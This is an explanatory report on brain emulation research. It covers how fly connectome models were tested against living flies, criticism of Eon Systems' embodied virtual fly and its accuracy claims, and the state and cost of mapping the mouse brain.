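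Seven of the 15 pathways passed in full, including sugar driving MN9, bitter suppressing it, and detectors of approaching objects driving the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the escape jump. Four more worked only in part or only with something added, and four failed.

In this model, pathways that supplied at least 2% of the target neuron's input synapses could activate it if the stimulus was strong enough. One pathway that supplied 0.5% could not, nor could those that supplied 0.03% or less, so the boundary probably lies between 0.5% and 2%. If the rule holds in living flies, modellers could use it to judge where they can trust a wiring map by itself.

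Minnick and colleagues traced several of the failures to particular omissions. In the model, the giant fibre did not activate the motor neuron for jumping. In a real fly, gap junctions connect the two cells, but the map records only 13 chemical synapses between them. When the team added an artificial connection to stand in for the gap junctions, the signal reached the motor neuron.

In a living fly, a steering neuron called DNa02 shortens the strides of the legs on its own side, which turns the fly that way. The model's leg neurons were silent, so DNa02 could only increase their activity. The model still passed the steering test, which required more leg activity on the side of the active neuron, but in a simulated body this turned the fly the wrong way. When the team gave every neuron a weak background input, DNa02 correctly reduced leg activity on its own side, though by slightly too little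 to pass. The background input also masked the response to sugar, so the model failed the sugar test.

The sugar pathway also responded much more weakly than before. Shiu and colleagues had chosen W so that 100 spikes a second in the sugar neurons would drive MN9 strongly. On the new map, MN9 stayed silent at that rate and fired only about twice a second when the sugar neurons fired 200 times a second. One likely reason is that synapses are counted differently in the two maps. For example, the average cell in the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells, has about 37 outgoing synapses in the new map, against about 200 in an earlier map of a whole brain. If so, W's value of 0.275 millivolts depends partly on how FlyWire counts synapses, and modellers may have to retune W for each new map.

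The model was least accurate for smell. A smell activates 5 to 10% of these mushroom-body cells in a real fly, but it activated 68% of them in the model, and they kept firing after the smell was gone. The activity came mainly from a loop of excitatory connections earlier in the pathway, and the team had to cut one class of synapse to 15% of its strength to bring the response into the real range. The software had also assigned the wrong transmitter to a neuron that normally inhibits these cells, but correcting that did not solve the problem.

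Minnick and colleagues then added a learning rule that weakens the mushroom body's output synapses when the fly receives a punishment signal. With the original settings, these synapses weakened almost as much without a smell as with one, because the cells were firing anyway. With the reduced synapses, the output synapses weakened only when smell and punishment came together, as in real learning. Modellers will therefore have to get the whole-brain model's ordinary activity right before adding plasticity.

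### Comparisons with scrambled wiring

Shiu and colleagues had also tested their model with the connection strengths randomly shuffled. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 run out of 100 with the shuffled strengths. This looks like strong evidence that the details of the wiring matter.

Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, identifies a weakness in comparisons between real and scrambled wiring. Modellers usually adjust the values that the wiring map doesn't provide until the model with the real wiring works, then use the same values in the scrambled versions, even though they were chosen to suit a different network. Shiu and colleagues' comparison has this weakness, although they tuned only one value, W. With a larger W, some scrambled brains might also activate MN9, though probably along with many neurons that sugar does not activate in a fly.

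Liu compared real and scrambled wiring in three ways: with parameter values tuned to the real wiring, with values tuned separately for each wiring, and with values tuned separately but kept within the range that measurements in flies allow. One of the circuits was a model of the mushroom body that had to learn whether each of 60 smells was good or bad. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the real output wiring scored 0.09 higher than a scrambled version in the first two comparisons, but 0.09 lower when values had to stay within the realistic range.

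The reversal depended on what share of the active cells belonged to one subtype. Imaging suggests that this share is about 44% in flies, and at that level the model with the real wiring did not learn. Liu concludes that the model is inadequate there, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the fly's wiring is good for learning.

Other claims held up in all three comparisons. Flies have separate dopamine neurons for reward and punishment, and keeping them separate improved learning no matter how Liu tuned the networks. The compass circuit also needed its real layout to keep a stable record of the fly's heading.

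Liu also tested a mirror image of the visual model's wiring. The mirrored network can detect motion almost as accurately as the original if it is given suitable values. But when it used the original's values, it did worse than a network whose connections Liu had scrambled in space, and this happened in all 50 trained networks. Testing a circuit with values taken from another can therefore make a good circuit rank below a bad one.

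It also matters which connections are scrambled. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, randomly wired networks at first outperformed a simplified fly connectome when both evolved to control a simulated animal. Scrambling had created shortcuts from sensory to motor neurons, and the result changed when the random networks kept the fly's own connections there.

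Training can also give a connectome abilities unrelated to the fly. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* kept the fly's pattern of connections and taught the network to add numbers such as 38 and 45 by training the strength of each connection. A trained model's success at a task is therefore poor evidence that the fly's brain does the task in the same way. The visual model has better support because it also predicted the responses of individual cells.

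### What to record for the fly

In 2024, a model built almost entirely from the fly's wiring map predicted what happens when experimenters switch particular neurons on or off. A forecaster could reasonably count this as a milestone reached. No worm model had passed a perturbation test on this scale, even though the worm's map is almost 40 years older.

However, the result covers a small part of what a fly does. Feeding and antennal grooming use short pathways from a sense organ to a few output neurons, and the rest of the model's brain is silent while they run. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* suggests why the model may work for these behaviors. Its analysis of the wiring found that activity is best described by small groups of neurons that hardly affect one another, though experimenters still have to confirm this by stimulating the neurons. If that is right, a model can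 predict feeding correctly while being wrong about most of the brain, so success in one circuit is weak evidence that the model is right about the others.

Circuits that hold information over time will probably be harder to model. The feeding predictions held under a 30% change in the strength of every synapse. But in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, changing the connection strengths in the trained compass networks by 1% raised the typical error in heading from 3 degrees to 21. Synapse counts from current maps are far less accurate than that, so modellers will need recordings or some other way to set the strengths.

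This approach also suits the fly because fly brains vary so little between individuals. Mineault points out that wiring drives much of a fly's behaviour, whereas in the mammalian cortex more depends on learning. Members of the public built virtual flies from the male map in September 2026, but Mineault concluded that "we have not uploaded flies", and the same applies to the research models. None of them contains what a particular fly has learned, and a simulated brain that is silent until the fly tastes sugar lacks most of a real fly's normal brain activity.

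The next result to watch for is a model that both responds to sugar and steers in the right direction, using the same settings for both and with its whole brain active. Minnick and colleagues have published the pathways and the thresholds for passing, so other groups can now try this on either of the maps that include the nerve cord.

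## Simulated flies that walk: what lifelike behaviour can and cannot prove

A March 2026 video from Eon Systems appears to show a fly that responds to sugar and steers. The virtual fly follows a taste trail across a sandpit, stops to clean its antennae when dust builds up, then walks on to a piece of banana and eats. Dots in the shape of a fly's brain flicker beside it. Alex Wissner-Gross, a cofounder, called this the first "embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". Michael Andregg, the chief executive, called it a "real uploaded animal", as The Verge reported in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026).

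An embodied model is a brain model connected to a simulated or robotic body, so that its outputs change its inputs. In Eon's fly, the simulated brain does not move the legs, although viewers naturally assume that it does. A forecaster who wants to use the video as evidence therefore needs to know which parts of the behaviour came from the brain model.

### One pass through the loop

Eon built its fly mostly from parts that other groups had published. The brain is the whole-brain model from Berkeley, whose lead author, Philip Shiu, now works at Eon. The body is NeuroMechFly, which has 87 joints and a shape copied from an X-ray scan of a real fly. A physics engine called MuJoCo calculates how the body moves when forces act on it. Eon Systems describes a loop that runs roughly as follows:

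1. Something happens in the virtual world. A leg touches food, for example, or dust collects on the antennae.
2. Software activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. Food activates sugar-sensing neurons, and dust activates touch-sensitive neurons of the antennae.
3. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. Each synapse in the model has a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, so a signal can cross at most eight synapses in that time.
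4. Software reads the activity of a few output neurons. DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, oDN1 controls forward speed, a group of antennal neurons triggers grooming, and MN9 triggers feeding.
5. Programs called controllers convert these signals into movements of the joints. Their developers trained them by imitation learning, which means adjusting a program until its movements match those of real flies.
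6. The physics engine moves the body for 15 milliseconds. The fly's new position changes what it senses, and the loop starts again.

Brain and body therefore exchange signals about 67 times a second, which Eon says may be too slow for some behaviours.

Most of the neurons in step 4 are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. A fly has more than 1,000 of them, and they often work in groups, with some recruiting others. Eon compares the few it chose to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict a lot about the car without simulating the engine. That is a reasonable way to predict where a car will go, but it would not show that anyone had copied the engine.

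### What the wiring contributed

| Part of the loop | Basis | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Routes from sensory to output neurons | connectome | simplified neurons, with signs inferred from transmitters |
| Strength of a single synapse | tuned | one value for the whole brain, chosen in 2024 |
| Effect of taste or dust on sensory neurons | set by hand | how fast each stimulus makes them fire |
| Effect of output neurons on the body | set by hand | for example, how sharply DNa02 turns the fly |
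| Leg movements in walking and grooming | trained | controllers that imitate real flies |
| Activity of visual neurons | connectome and training | a separate model of the visual system |

Eating is the behaviour that depends most on the connectome, since the signal from sugar to MN9 passes through it. But Shiu and colleagues had already tested the feeding and grooming circuits against living flies, so putting the same circuits in a body adds little evidence about them.

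Steering could have been a more informative test. When Minnick and colleagues ran the same equations on a map that includes the nerve cord, activating DNa02 turned a simulated body the wrong way. Eon's fly could not fail like this because its builders decided what DNa02 does to the body and did not simulate the cord. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the cord convert the brain's commands into leg movements, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the announcement.

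Andregg explained in M2now's *Flies In The Machine* that Eon left these neurons out because the scan behind the FlyWire map did not include the fly's body, so the company could not trace the motor neurons. Eon plans to scan brain and body together in future.

Vision contributed almost nothing to the simulated fly's behaviour. Eon Systems used the visual motion model of Lappalainen and colleagues to calculate how the fly's visual neurons would respond, then fed this activity into the brain model. Eon calls the result "somewhat 'decorative'" because it does not substantially affect what the fly does. In the brain model, neurons that detect an approaching object do activate neurons for escape, but Eon has not yet given the body an escape response. According to the Carboncopies Foundation, the flickering brain in the video shows activity from the visual model, so the flickering has little to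 do with the behaviour on screen.

A much simpler program could plausibly produce the same video. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* suggests three rules: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The controllers would make the result look much the same. Carboncopies points out that the setting also helps a simple program look lifelike, because the fly meets one task at a time and there may be only one sensible action at each moment.

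Simulated flies could also move realistically without any connectome. The developers of NeuroMechFly had already published a video of their fly doing a similar task. In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial network to control a different fly body, which walked and flew along paths they chose. A simulated fly's graceful walk is therefore evidence of the quality of its body and training.

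Eon is much more cautious in its written account than in its social media posts. It describes the fly as "a research platform and a demonstration platform" and warns readers not to take it as proof that wiring alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour. It expects a wider range of behaviour to need more recordings and some additional learning. Shiu told The Transmitter (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*) that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

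Andregg defended the word "upload" by saying that there are different levels of uploading. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* replies that, by this standard, the Berkeley model and the visual model were already partial uploads in 2024. A forecaster who accepts the looser meaning should therefore date the milestone to 2024, though nobody has reached it under the stricter meanings.

Eon also claimed, in an extract of the announcement that Human Progress reprinted, that the demonstration closed the loop from perception to action "for the first time in a whole-brain emulation". BAAIWorm had closed a similar loop for the worm in 2024, but with fewer than half of the worm's neurons. Eon's claim to be first therefore depends on calling the Berkeley model a whole-brain emulation.

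### Where 91% and 95% came from

Two accuracy figures spread with the video, and neither appears to measure the virtual fly.

The announcement said that the 2024 model had predicted "motor behavior at 95% accuracy" without having a body. The news site Futurism then described this as accuracy in predicting the movements of "the simulated fly", although the 2024 model had no simulated body. The figure almost certainly comes from Shiu and colleagues' screen of 106 cell types, where always predicting no proboscis movement would have been 87% accurate.

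Andregg gave the other figure, "91% behavior accuracy", in a thread about the new fly, and M2now reported it as the result of Eon's work. The Verge's reporter, who had studied animal behaviour at university, could not tell what the number meant, and Eon's technical post does not explain it. The figure matches another result in the 2024 paper, where 91% of 164 testable predictions agreed with experiments. Those predictions concerned taste and antennal grooming, for instance whether a certain neuron responds to water.

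A true accuracy figure for the virtual fly would have to come from comparing its behaviour with films of real flies. Eon could compare how directly virtual and real flies walk to food, or how long they groom after being dusted. Alexander Bates of Harvard, whose team mapped the female brain and nerve cord, noted that the virtual fly does not fly, and told The Verge that it needed testing against real data with "clearly defined metrics".

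Outsiders could not run the test themselves when the video came out. Eon had published code for the brain model, which was based on the 2024 paper, but not the new part that connected it to the body, according to The Decoder's article *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, a group at the University of Washington posted its "digital sphinx", the simulated fly that walks with a worm's connectome in place of a brain. Bingni Brunton, Elliott Abe, Lawrence Hu and John Tuthill had begun the project in December 2025. Eon had approached Brunton and Tuthill earlier that year about working together, but no collaboration followed.

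Tuthill and colleagues connected three parts, which in outline work like this:

r(t+1) = F(W r(t), P s(t))

u(t) = D(r(t))

Here *s* is the readings from 148 sensors in the fly's body, which measure the angles of its legs and body and how fast they are changing. *P* is a set of random links that carry these readings to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, so a signal about the bend of a fly's knee might reach a neuron that a worm uses for smell. *W* is the worm's wiring, with strengths based on synapse counts, and *r* is the activity of its 302 neurons. *D*, the decoder, is an artificial neural network that converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into *u*, the turning forces for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs.

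The team trained only *D* and kept the random links and the worm's wiring fixed. It used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries movements, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. The score depended on how closely the simulated legs followed the recorded movements of real walking flies.

After training, the simulated fly walked with realistic joint movements and coordinated its legs as real flies do. The worm has no legs, and a fly has more leg motor neurons than the worm has neurons in total. The team concluded that a model can behave like an animal without resembling its biology.

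One example of realistic walking with a plainly wrong brain is enough to show that realistic walking does not prove a brain model right. The team goes further, arguing that a randomly connected network could have worked as well as the worm's wiring, because all the learning took place in the decoder. Computer scientists call this approach reservoir computing. A fixed network mixes its inputs into many different signals, and a trained program picks out a useful combination. The explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it by replacing the worm's wiring with a random network.

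The sphinx and Eon's fly both have a trained component between the brain model and the legs, and in both cases that component produces the walk. Eon linked a few neurons by hand to controllers that could already walk, while the sphinx's decoder had to learn to convert neural activity into leg forces. Eon had released so few details that the sphinx could hardly have been a copy of its fly.

### What the sphinx's reviewers asked for

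The journal eLife published the unrevised study with three reviews on 17 August 2026. The editors called the work "valuable" and the evidence for its basic claim "solid", but asked for more analysis and a fuller account of the methods.

The first reviewer of Tuthill and colleagues' paper thought they were right to challenge Eon's claims but should have been more rigorous. The reviewer asked for the missing comparisons with a random network in place of the connectome, a shuffled connectome, and some other simple system that changes over time. The reviewer added that copying a stretch of walking may not be hard, and that much published work on brains and behaviour lacks similar controls. On this view, the warning applies to academic models with many trained values as much as to Eon's.

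Two reviewers questioned whether the sphinx is as meaningless as its makers say. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, flies step rhythmically, and some of the worm's circuits can generate rhythms, so the decoder may have turned a real worm rhythm into steps. If so, the sphinx would still be a bad emulation of a fly, but how a rhythm becomes coordinated walking is reasonable to study. A real worm rhythm would also make the result less general. The third reviewer suspected that a worm's connectome would do worse at non-rhythmic tasks, such as navigating by sight.

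The team's paper partly answers this by attributing the rhythm in the worm's neurons to the fly's legs, whose sensors send a repeating signal with every step. The team has published its code, so anyone could check this explanation by cutting the signal and seeing whether the rhythm stops. They could also connect the sensors directly to the decoder. If the fly still walked after retraining, the worm's wiring would have been unnecessary.

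The third reviewer also asked how the team would have known that its model was useless if it had used a fly's connectome and sensible sensory links. The absurdity was obvious with a worm's connectome. But a wrong model of the fly would produce an equally good video, and no one could tell from the walking that the model was wrong.

### Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber

This became a practical problem in September 2026. Janelia, Google and their partners released the finished map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord on 3 September, and within two weeks members of the public had connected it to games and other virtual tasks.

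Evan Sinclair Smith, a computer science student at Georgia Tech, presented one of the first on 5 September. In his version of the building game Minecraft, events in the game stimulate a model based on the wiring map, and the model's activity influences whether the fly flies, grooms or looks for food. The Chinese site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) explains in *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026) that such projects combine the real wiring with rules that people designed. Other users had a virtual fly park a car and slice kebab meat.

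Bentley (2026), in *Google mapped the brain and nervous system of a fruit fly*, reported on versions for the shooting game Doom, Super Mario 64 and Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. Alex Wormuth, an engineer at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, made the Doom version. According to PCWPlus' *A Google lemodellezte egy gyümölcslégy agyát, és tudjátok, mit csinál most?*, each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and Wormuth's software converts the network's activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the software stimulates two dopamine neurons as a training signal. In principle, this design forms a complete loop from sensation to action and back, but it doesn't show whether the fly's wiring improves play. Wormuth could test that by scrambling the wiring map.

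Mineault, a neuroscientist who looked for the source code behind the demonstrations, concluded that most of those he could inspect do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said it was overtrained on one song and could not play others. The fly makes little use of what it sees. A program that had memorised the moves for that song could produce a similar video.

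Other projects respond to the game but hardly depend on the fly's wiring. Some put a very flexible trained program on top of the connectome, as the sphinx does. Others adjust the connectome through training to suit the game, much as researchers had already trained a fly connectome to add numbers. Mineault enjoyed the demonstrations and thought they might lead to some real science, but he considers a full loop through an unaltered connectome an unsolved research problem.

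### Making an embodied model informative

Biologists have already learned something new from some embodied models. The simulated zebrafish simZFish predicted types of neural response that its makers later found in living fish. Tuthill, one of the sphinx's makers, has used a simulation of the fly's wiring to identify a circuit that seems to control walking. But according to The Transmitter, most published connectome models have predicted simple functions that researchers already understood from recordings.

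Tuthill and colleagues think a useful virtual fly is possible if its builders base the links between brain and body on measurements. For example, an experimenter could record from the neuron DNa02 in a walking fly and measure how much the fly turns for each extra spike per second. If Eon fixed its steering link at the measured value before running the model, a simulated fly that turned too sharply would reveal an error in the brain model. While the link is adjustable, lowering its value can hide the same error. Eon itself suggests recording how descending neurons relate to behaviour.

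Builders also need controls, which are comparison runs that show whether the brain model made any difference:

| Control | What to do | Result that would support the brain model |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled wiring | shuffle the connections and repeat the task | the real wiring does clearly better |
| No brain model | replace it with simple rules or a direct link | performance falls |
| Silenced neurons | switch off neurons between senses and outputs | the same behaviours fail as in living flies |
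| Untrained tasks | use a new song or a new arena | the fly copes without retraining |
| Conflicting signals | present dust and sugar together | the fly chooses as real flies do |
| Blocked senses | blank the screen or replay old signals | behaviour that needs the missing sense stops |
| Internal activity | compare simulated neurons with recordings | neurons that nobody used for fitting also match |

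Scrambling the wiring is the control that Eon's model most clearly needs. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that modellers should ask whether a randomly connected network could produce the same behaviour. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia said that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in Eon's way might produce a walking fly, and that too little was public to tell whether Eon's model was more accurate than a random one. Liu's tests of scrambled wiring showed why modellers would have to tune the links to the body, and retrain any decoder, separately for each network.

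The comparison should also measure behaviour that the simulated body cannot produce by itself. Both networks would probably produce good steps, because the controllers generate them. Finding food from many starting points would be a better test, since the brain model has to determine when to turn and in which direction.

Silencing neurons can also mislead if the modeller picks the wrong ones. In Eon's fly, switching off the antennal descending neurons is certain to stop the grooming, because the builders made those neurons its trigger. Silencing neurons that lie deeper in the brain and that nobody has linked to the body by hand is a better test of the wiring.

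Shiu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their brain model before it had a body. The model predicted that silencing any of six types of neuron would weaken a fly's response to water, and that silencing any of five others would not. The researchers then silenced each type in living flies. Silencing weakened the response for five of the first six types and had no effect for four of the other five, so the model was right about 9 of the 11. Eon could now make similar predictions about walking and steering, which the model could not produce without a body, and publish them before anyone runs the experiments.

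The newer maps give builders a way to remove the trained controllers as well. Mineault calls the nerve cord a potential game changer because it contains the fly's own connections for carrying the brain's commands to its motor neurons. To use them, researchers still have to match thousands of sensory and motor neurons to the right sensors and muscles, and make the simulated muscles more realistic. If a simulated fly then walked without a program trained to imitate walking, its steps would be evidence about its nervous system.

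## The mouse: partial maps, large simulations and the price of a whole brain

Even an emulated fly that walked using its own nerve cord would be weak evidence about the cortex, the layered sheet on the surface of a mammal's brain, because flies don't have one. A mouse's cortex has about 10 million neurons and a person's has about 21 billion, according to the news site GeekWire.

The mouse would also test emulation on circuits that depend heavily on learning. Researchers can combine measurements from many flies because nearly every neuron in one fly belongs to a type found in another. Neurons in the mouse cortex also come in types, but their connections depend partly on the animal's experience, and researchers can't find a particular cell's counterpart in a second mouse.

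Of the animals usually treated as milestones, the mouse is the closest to humans and would cost by far the most to map. Its brain has about 500 times as many neurons as the fly's and about 11,000 times the volume, so each neuron takes up roughly 20 times as much tissue. Schons says that a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to proofread a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron.

### A cubic millimetre of visual cortex

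*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025), from the MICrONS consortium, describes the largest piece of mouse brain with both recordings and a dense wiring map. Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine held a mouse's head still over a treadmill and showed it about 84 minutes of video in each of 14 sessions. They used calcium imaging to record an estimated 75,909 excitatory neurons.

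The Allen Institute then cut the same piece of cortex into nearly 28,000 slices. Staff watched the cutting machine around the clock for 12 days so they could stop it if it was about to lose several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes took six months to photograph the slices. Software at Princeton University traced the cells and detected 524 million synapses. In spot checks, the software found 89% of the real synapses, and 96% of its detections were correct. Zanichelli and colleagues put the number of neurons in the piece at about 120,000, or under 0.2% of the mouse's total.

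This is the cubic millimetre Crick said it was no use asking for, but its wiring diagram is not yet exact. The software is good at tracing dendrites, the branches that receive signals. When it assigned an incoming synapse to a cell, it was right 99% of the time. It is much worse at tracing axons, the thin branches that send signals. One excitatory axon runs for 18.9 millimetres inside a block little more than a millimetre across.

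Proofreaders had corrected the axons of 1,433 neurons by the 2025 release, though they had followed some much further than others. An axon needs between 100 and 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 a week, so each axon takes from about a day to more than two weeks.

A corrected axon gives modellers a lot of data. Bae and colleagues describe one neuron with 1,412 outgoing synapses, of which 1,053 lead to an identifiable cell. For 365 of the synapses, researchers also have recordings from the receiving neuron, so they can compare how the two cells responded to the same video.

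The recordings are also incomplete, because they cover only excitatory neurons and no single session captured all 75,909 recorded neurons. Experts matched 15,439 of these neurons to cells in the map by hand, and two automatic methods agreed on matches for 29,620. Many axons that influence these cells also begin outside the block, where nobody traced them.

### Predicting how a mouse neuron will respond

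Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained an artificial neural network to predict how neurons in the mouse's visual cortex respond to videos. It has four parts:

1. The perspective module uses eye tracking to work out how the screen looked from where the mouse's eye was pointing.
2. The modulation module turns the mouse's running speed and pupil size into a signal that represents its alertness.
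3. The core combines both and extracts features of the video, such as edges and motion, taking account of recent frames.
4. The readout assigns each neuron one position in the visual field and predicts its activity as a weighted sum of 512 features at that position.

The team trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, then froze it and fitted only the other three parts for each new mouse. With under 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse, the model was as accurate as models trained from scratch on more than an hour of recordings.

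The score was a normalised correlation:

CC_norm = r / r_max

Here *r* is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, and r_max is the correlation a perfect model would achieve, which is below 1 because a neuron responds differently each time the mouse sees the same video. A perfect score is 1. For the MICrONS mouse, the median neuron scored between 0.58 and 0.76, depending on the session. Judging by the squares of those scores, the model captured roughly a third to three-fifths of the variation that a perfect model could predict.

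The model also predicted responses to flashing dots, drifting striped patches and moving noise, although the team had trained it only on natural videos. In three other mice, the team compared the angle that drew each neuron's strongest response in the model with the angle that did so in the animal. For the most strongly tuned 11% of neurons, the two angles typically differed by 4 degrees. Researchers can therefore keep doing visual experiments on a model of the MICrONS mouse after slicing its brain.

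The model is still a simulation, not an emulation. Wang and colleagues used no wiring data to train it, and the units in its core do not correspond to neurons in the mouse. The modelled neurons also have no effect on one another, because each one's activity comes straight from the core. If a modeller switched one off, the others would not change, whereas in a mouse some would. Such a model could therefore fail a perturbation test even if it predicted every recording perfectly.

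The model's learned weights contain some information about anatomy. A simple classifier given a neuron's 512 weights identified which of four visual areas the neuron was in with 68% accuracy (chance was 25%), and which of 11 cell types it belonged to with 32% accuracy (chance was 9%). Another MICrONS team found that the weights helped predict which neurons connect, beyond what the closeness of their branches would explain.

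These results show that structure and function are related in the mammalian cortex, as emulation requires. But the detail-first strategy requires researchers to infer activity from structure accurately enough to model individual neurons, and identifying a cell's type a third of the time falls far short of that.

### A whole cortex on a supercomputer

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team announced a simulation of the entire mouse cortex, run on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The simulation contains almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*.

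Each simulated neuron is a branching tree of hundreds of compartments. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that the computer took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. He said simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

The neurons are more realistic than the wiring. The team took the neurons' properties from the Allen Cell Types Database, which holds measurements of real cells. For the connections it used the Allen Connectivity Atlas, which shows how strongly one region projects to another but not which neurons connect. *Realistic coupling enables flexible macroscopic traveling waves in the mouse cortex* reports that no neuron-by-neuron map of the whole mouse brain exists. The team therefore had to place individual synapses using statistical rules, so a synapse in the model does not correspond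 to any particular synapse in a mouse.

The model has more neuron detail than Zanichelli and colleagues' standard for a minimal emulation requires, since the standard allows neurons with no shape. It fails the standard on connectivity because it lacks an accurate connectome, and on coverage because the cortex contains only about a seventh of the mouse's 70 million neurons. It also has no plasticity or neuromodulation, and its sensory input is crude. Arkhipov told GeekWire that getting a model this large to run doesn't guarantee that it has everything it needs or gets the biology right.

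He also estimated that Fugaku could hold a simulation of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons. Other groups have simulated larger networks of simpler neurons. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Like the Fudan University team in 2024, they derived the wiring from MRI scans.

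Their software can save memory by recalculating synapses from a fixed rule instead of storing them. Modellers could not do this with a measured connectome, because no short rule would reproduce trillions of observed connections. So the size of the largest simulation is a poor indicator of progress towards emulation.

### Estimates from $70 billion to $100 million

In 2023 Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research, published a report on what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. According to Schons's summary, 20 electron microscopes would run for five years at a cost of $200–300 million and produce about 500 petabytes of images. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the project would take up to 17 years.

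Accounts of the Wellcome report's projection differ. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* puts it at about 15 years and $10 billion. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops mapping methods, also counts the use of software to align the images and trace the cells, at $400 million a year for two years, which brings the total to about $8–22 billion.

Wellcome put the proofreading at about 100,000 person-years, or about three hours for each of 70 million neurons. Schons mentions 40 hours a neuron, which would take 1.4 million person-years. The two figures may assume different standards for a finished neuron, so comparing cost estimates requires knowing which standard each one uses.

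Schons's essay contains several prices of its own. The table converts them to a common scale using 70 million neurons.

| Estimate | Total | Per neuron | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons, current price of proofreading alone | $70 billion | $1,000 | people correct each neuron |
| Wellcome, 2023, imaging and proofreading | $7–21 billion | $100–300 | technology of the time |
| Schons, price at which a map becomes affordable | about $1 billion | about $10 | a target, not a forecast |
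| Schons, first map | low hundreds of millions | a few dollars | almost no human proofreading |
| Schons, the opening of his essay | $100 million | $1.40 | new methods, over about five years |
| Schons, later maps | tens of millions | under $1.40 | microscopes already paid for |

His estimate for a first map is at least twice the $100 million figure, and the two are hard to reconcile. The higher estimate is safer to quote for the first mouse connectome because it includes the cost of buying the microscopes. Both depend on methods that nobody has yet used on a whole mouse brain.

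### Better tracing, swollen tissue and barcodes

Google released the tracing software PATHFINDER in May 2025. Older software leaves many neurons in fragments, and people have to decide which pieces belong together. PATHFINDER generates possible ways to join the fragments, and a neural network trained on thousands of verified neurons checks whether each resulting shape looks like a real cell. This lets the software reject many of the mistakes that people used to catch. In tests on axons from mouse cortex, PATHFINDER made proofreading up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain.

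With PATHFINDER, one hour of proofreading covers about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue. At that rate, proofreading a mouse brain would take 3,100 to 3,400 person-years. In April 2026, Google Research reported that training the software on artificial neuron shapes cut errors by 4.4%, which would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. If the work falls in proportion to the errors, this implies a similar total of about 3,600 person-years before the improvement.

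At the $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year implied by the Wellcome figures, proofreading would now cost roughly $220–760 million. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise say that the latest software has brought the cost of proofreading down to about that of imaging. Adding Wellcome's price for imaging and E11 Bio's figure for alignment and tracing gives a total of about $1.2–1.9 billion. PATHFINDER cuts the estimated cost by around 90%, but the total is still well above $100 million. Imaging alone would cost two or three times that much with electron microscopes.

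Expansion microscopy could make imaging cheaper. Technicians soak the tissue in a polymer that swells, stretching it to as much as 20 times its original width. An ordinary light microscope can distinguish details about 200 nanometres apart, so in tissue stretched 20 times it could in principle distinguish details originally 10 nanometres apart. Researchers have achieved about 20 nanometres in practice, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, which is fine enough to trace neurons densely in mouse cortex.

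Swelling a mouse brain to 20 times its original size in each direction would leave about 3.6 litres of material to image. Separate teams have scanned whole mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes could, but at lower resolution. No one has yet combined that speed with the detail needed to trace every neuron.

Unlike electron microscopes, light microscopes can also show colour, so researchers can stain particular proteins and see, for example, which receptors a synapse has. This helps modellers work out whether the synapse is excitatory or inhibitory.

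E11 Bio uses colour to make neurons easier to trace. In its method, PRISM, each neuron produces its own combination of marker proteins, which acts as a barcode. If software loses track of an axon where the image is poor, it can look for a fragment with the same barcode on the other side of the gap. If there were 20 marker proteins, and each had an even chance of being present in a neuron independently of the others, there would be about a million possible barcodes. In a cubic millimetre with 120,000 neurons, roughly one neuron in nine would share its barcode with another, though software could usually tell them apart by their positions.

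E11 Bio says it chose to work on proofreading because proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost of a mouse map. PATHFINDER has since weakened that argument, but barcodes would still be valuable if they removed the last few thousand person-years of work. So far, automatic matching has been shown only in small demonstrations.

### BRAIN CONNECTS in late 2026

The US National Institutes of Health launched the main public programme for mapping the mouse brain, BRAIN CONNECTS, in 2023. According to Schons, it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and build the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033. Zanichelli and colleagues say current projects target 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the brain, which is about ten times the MICrONS volume.

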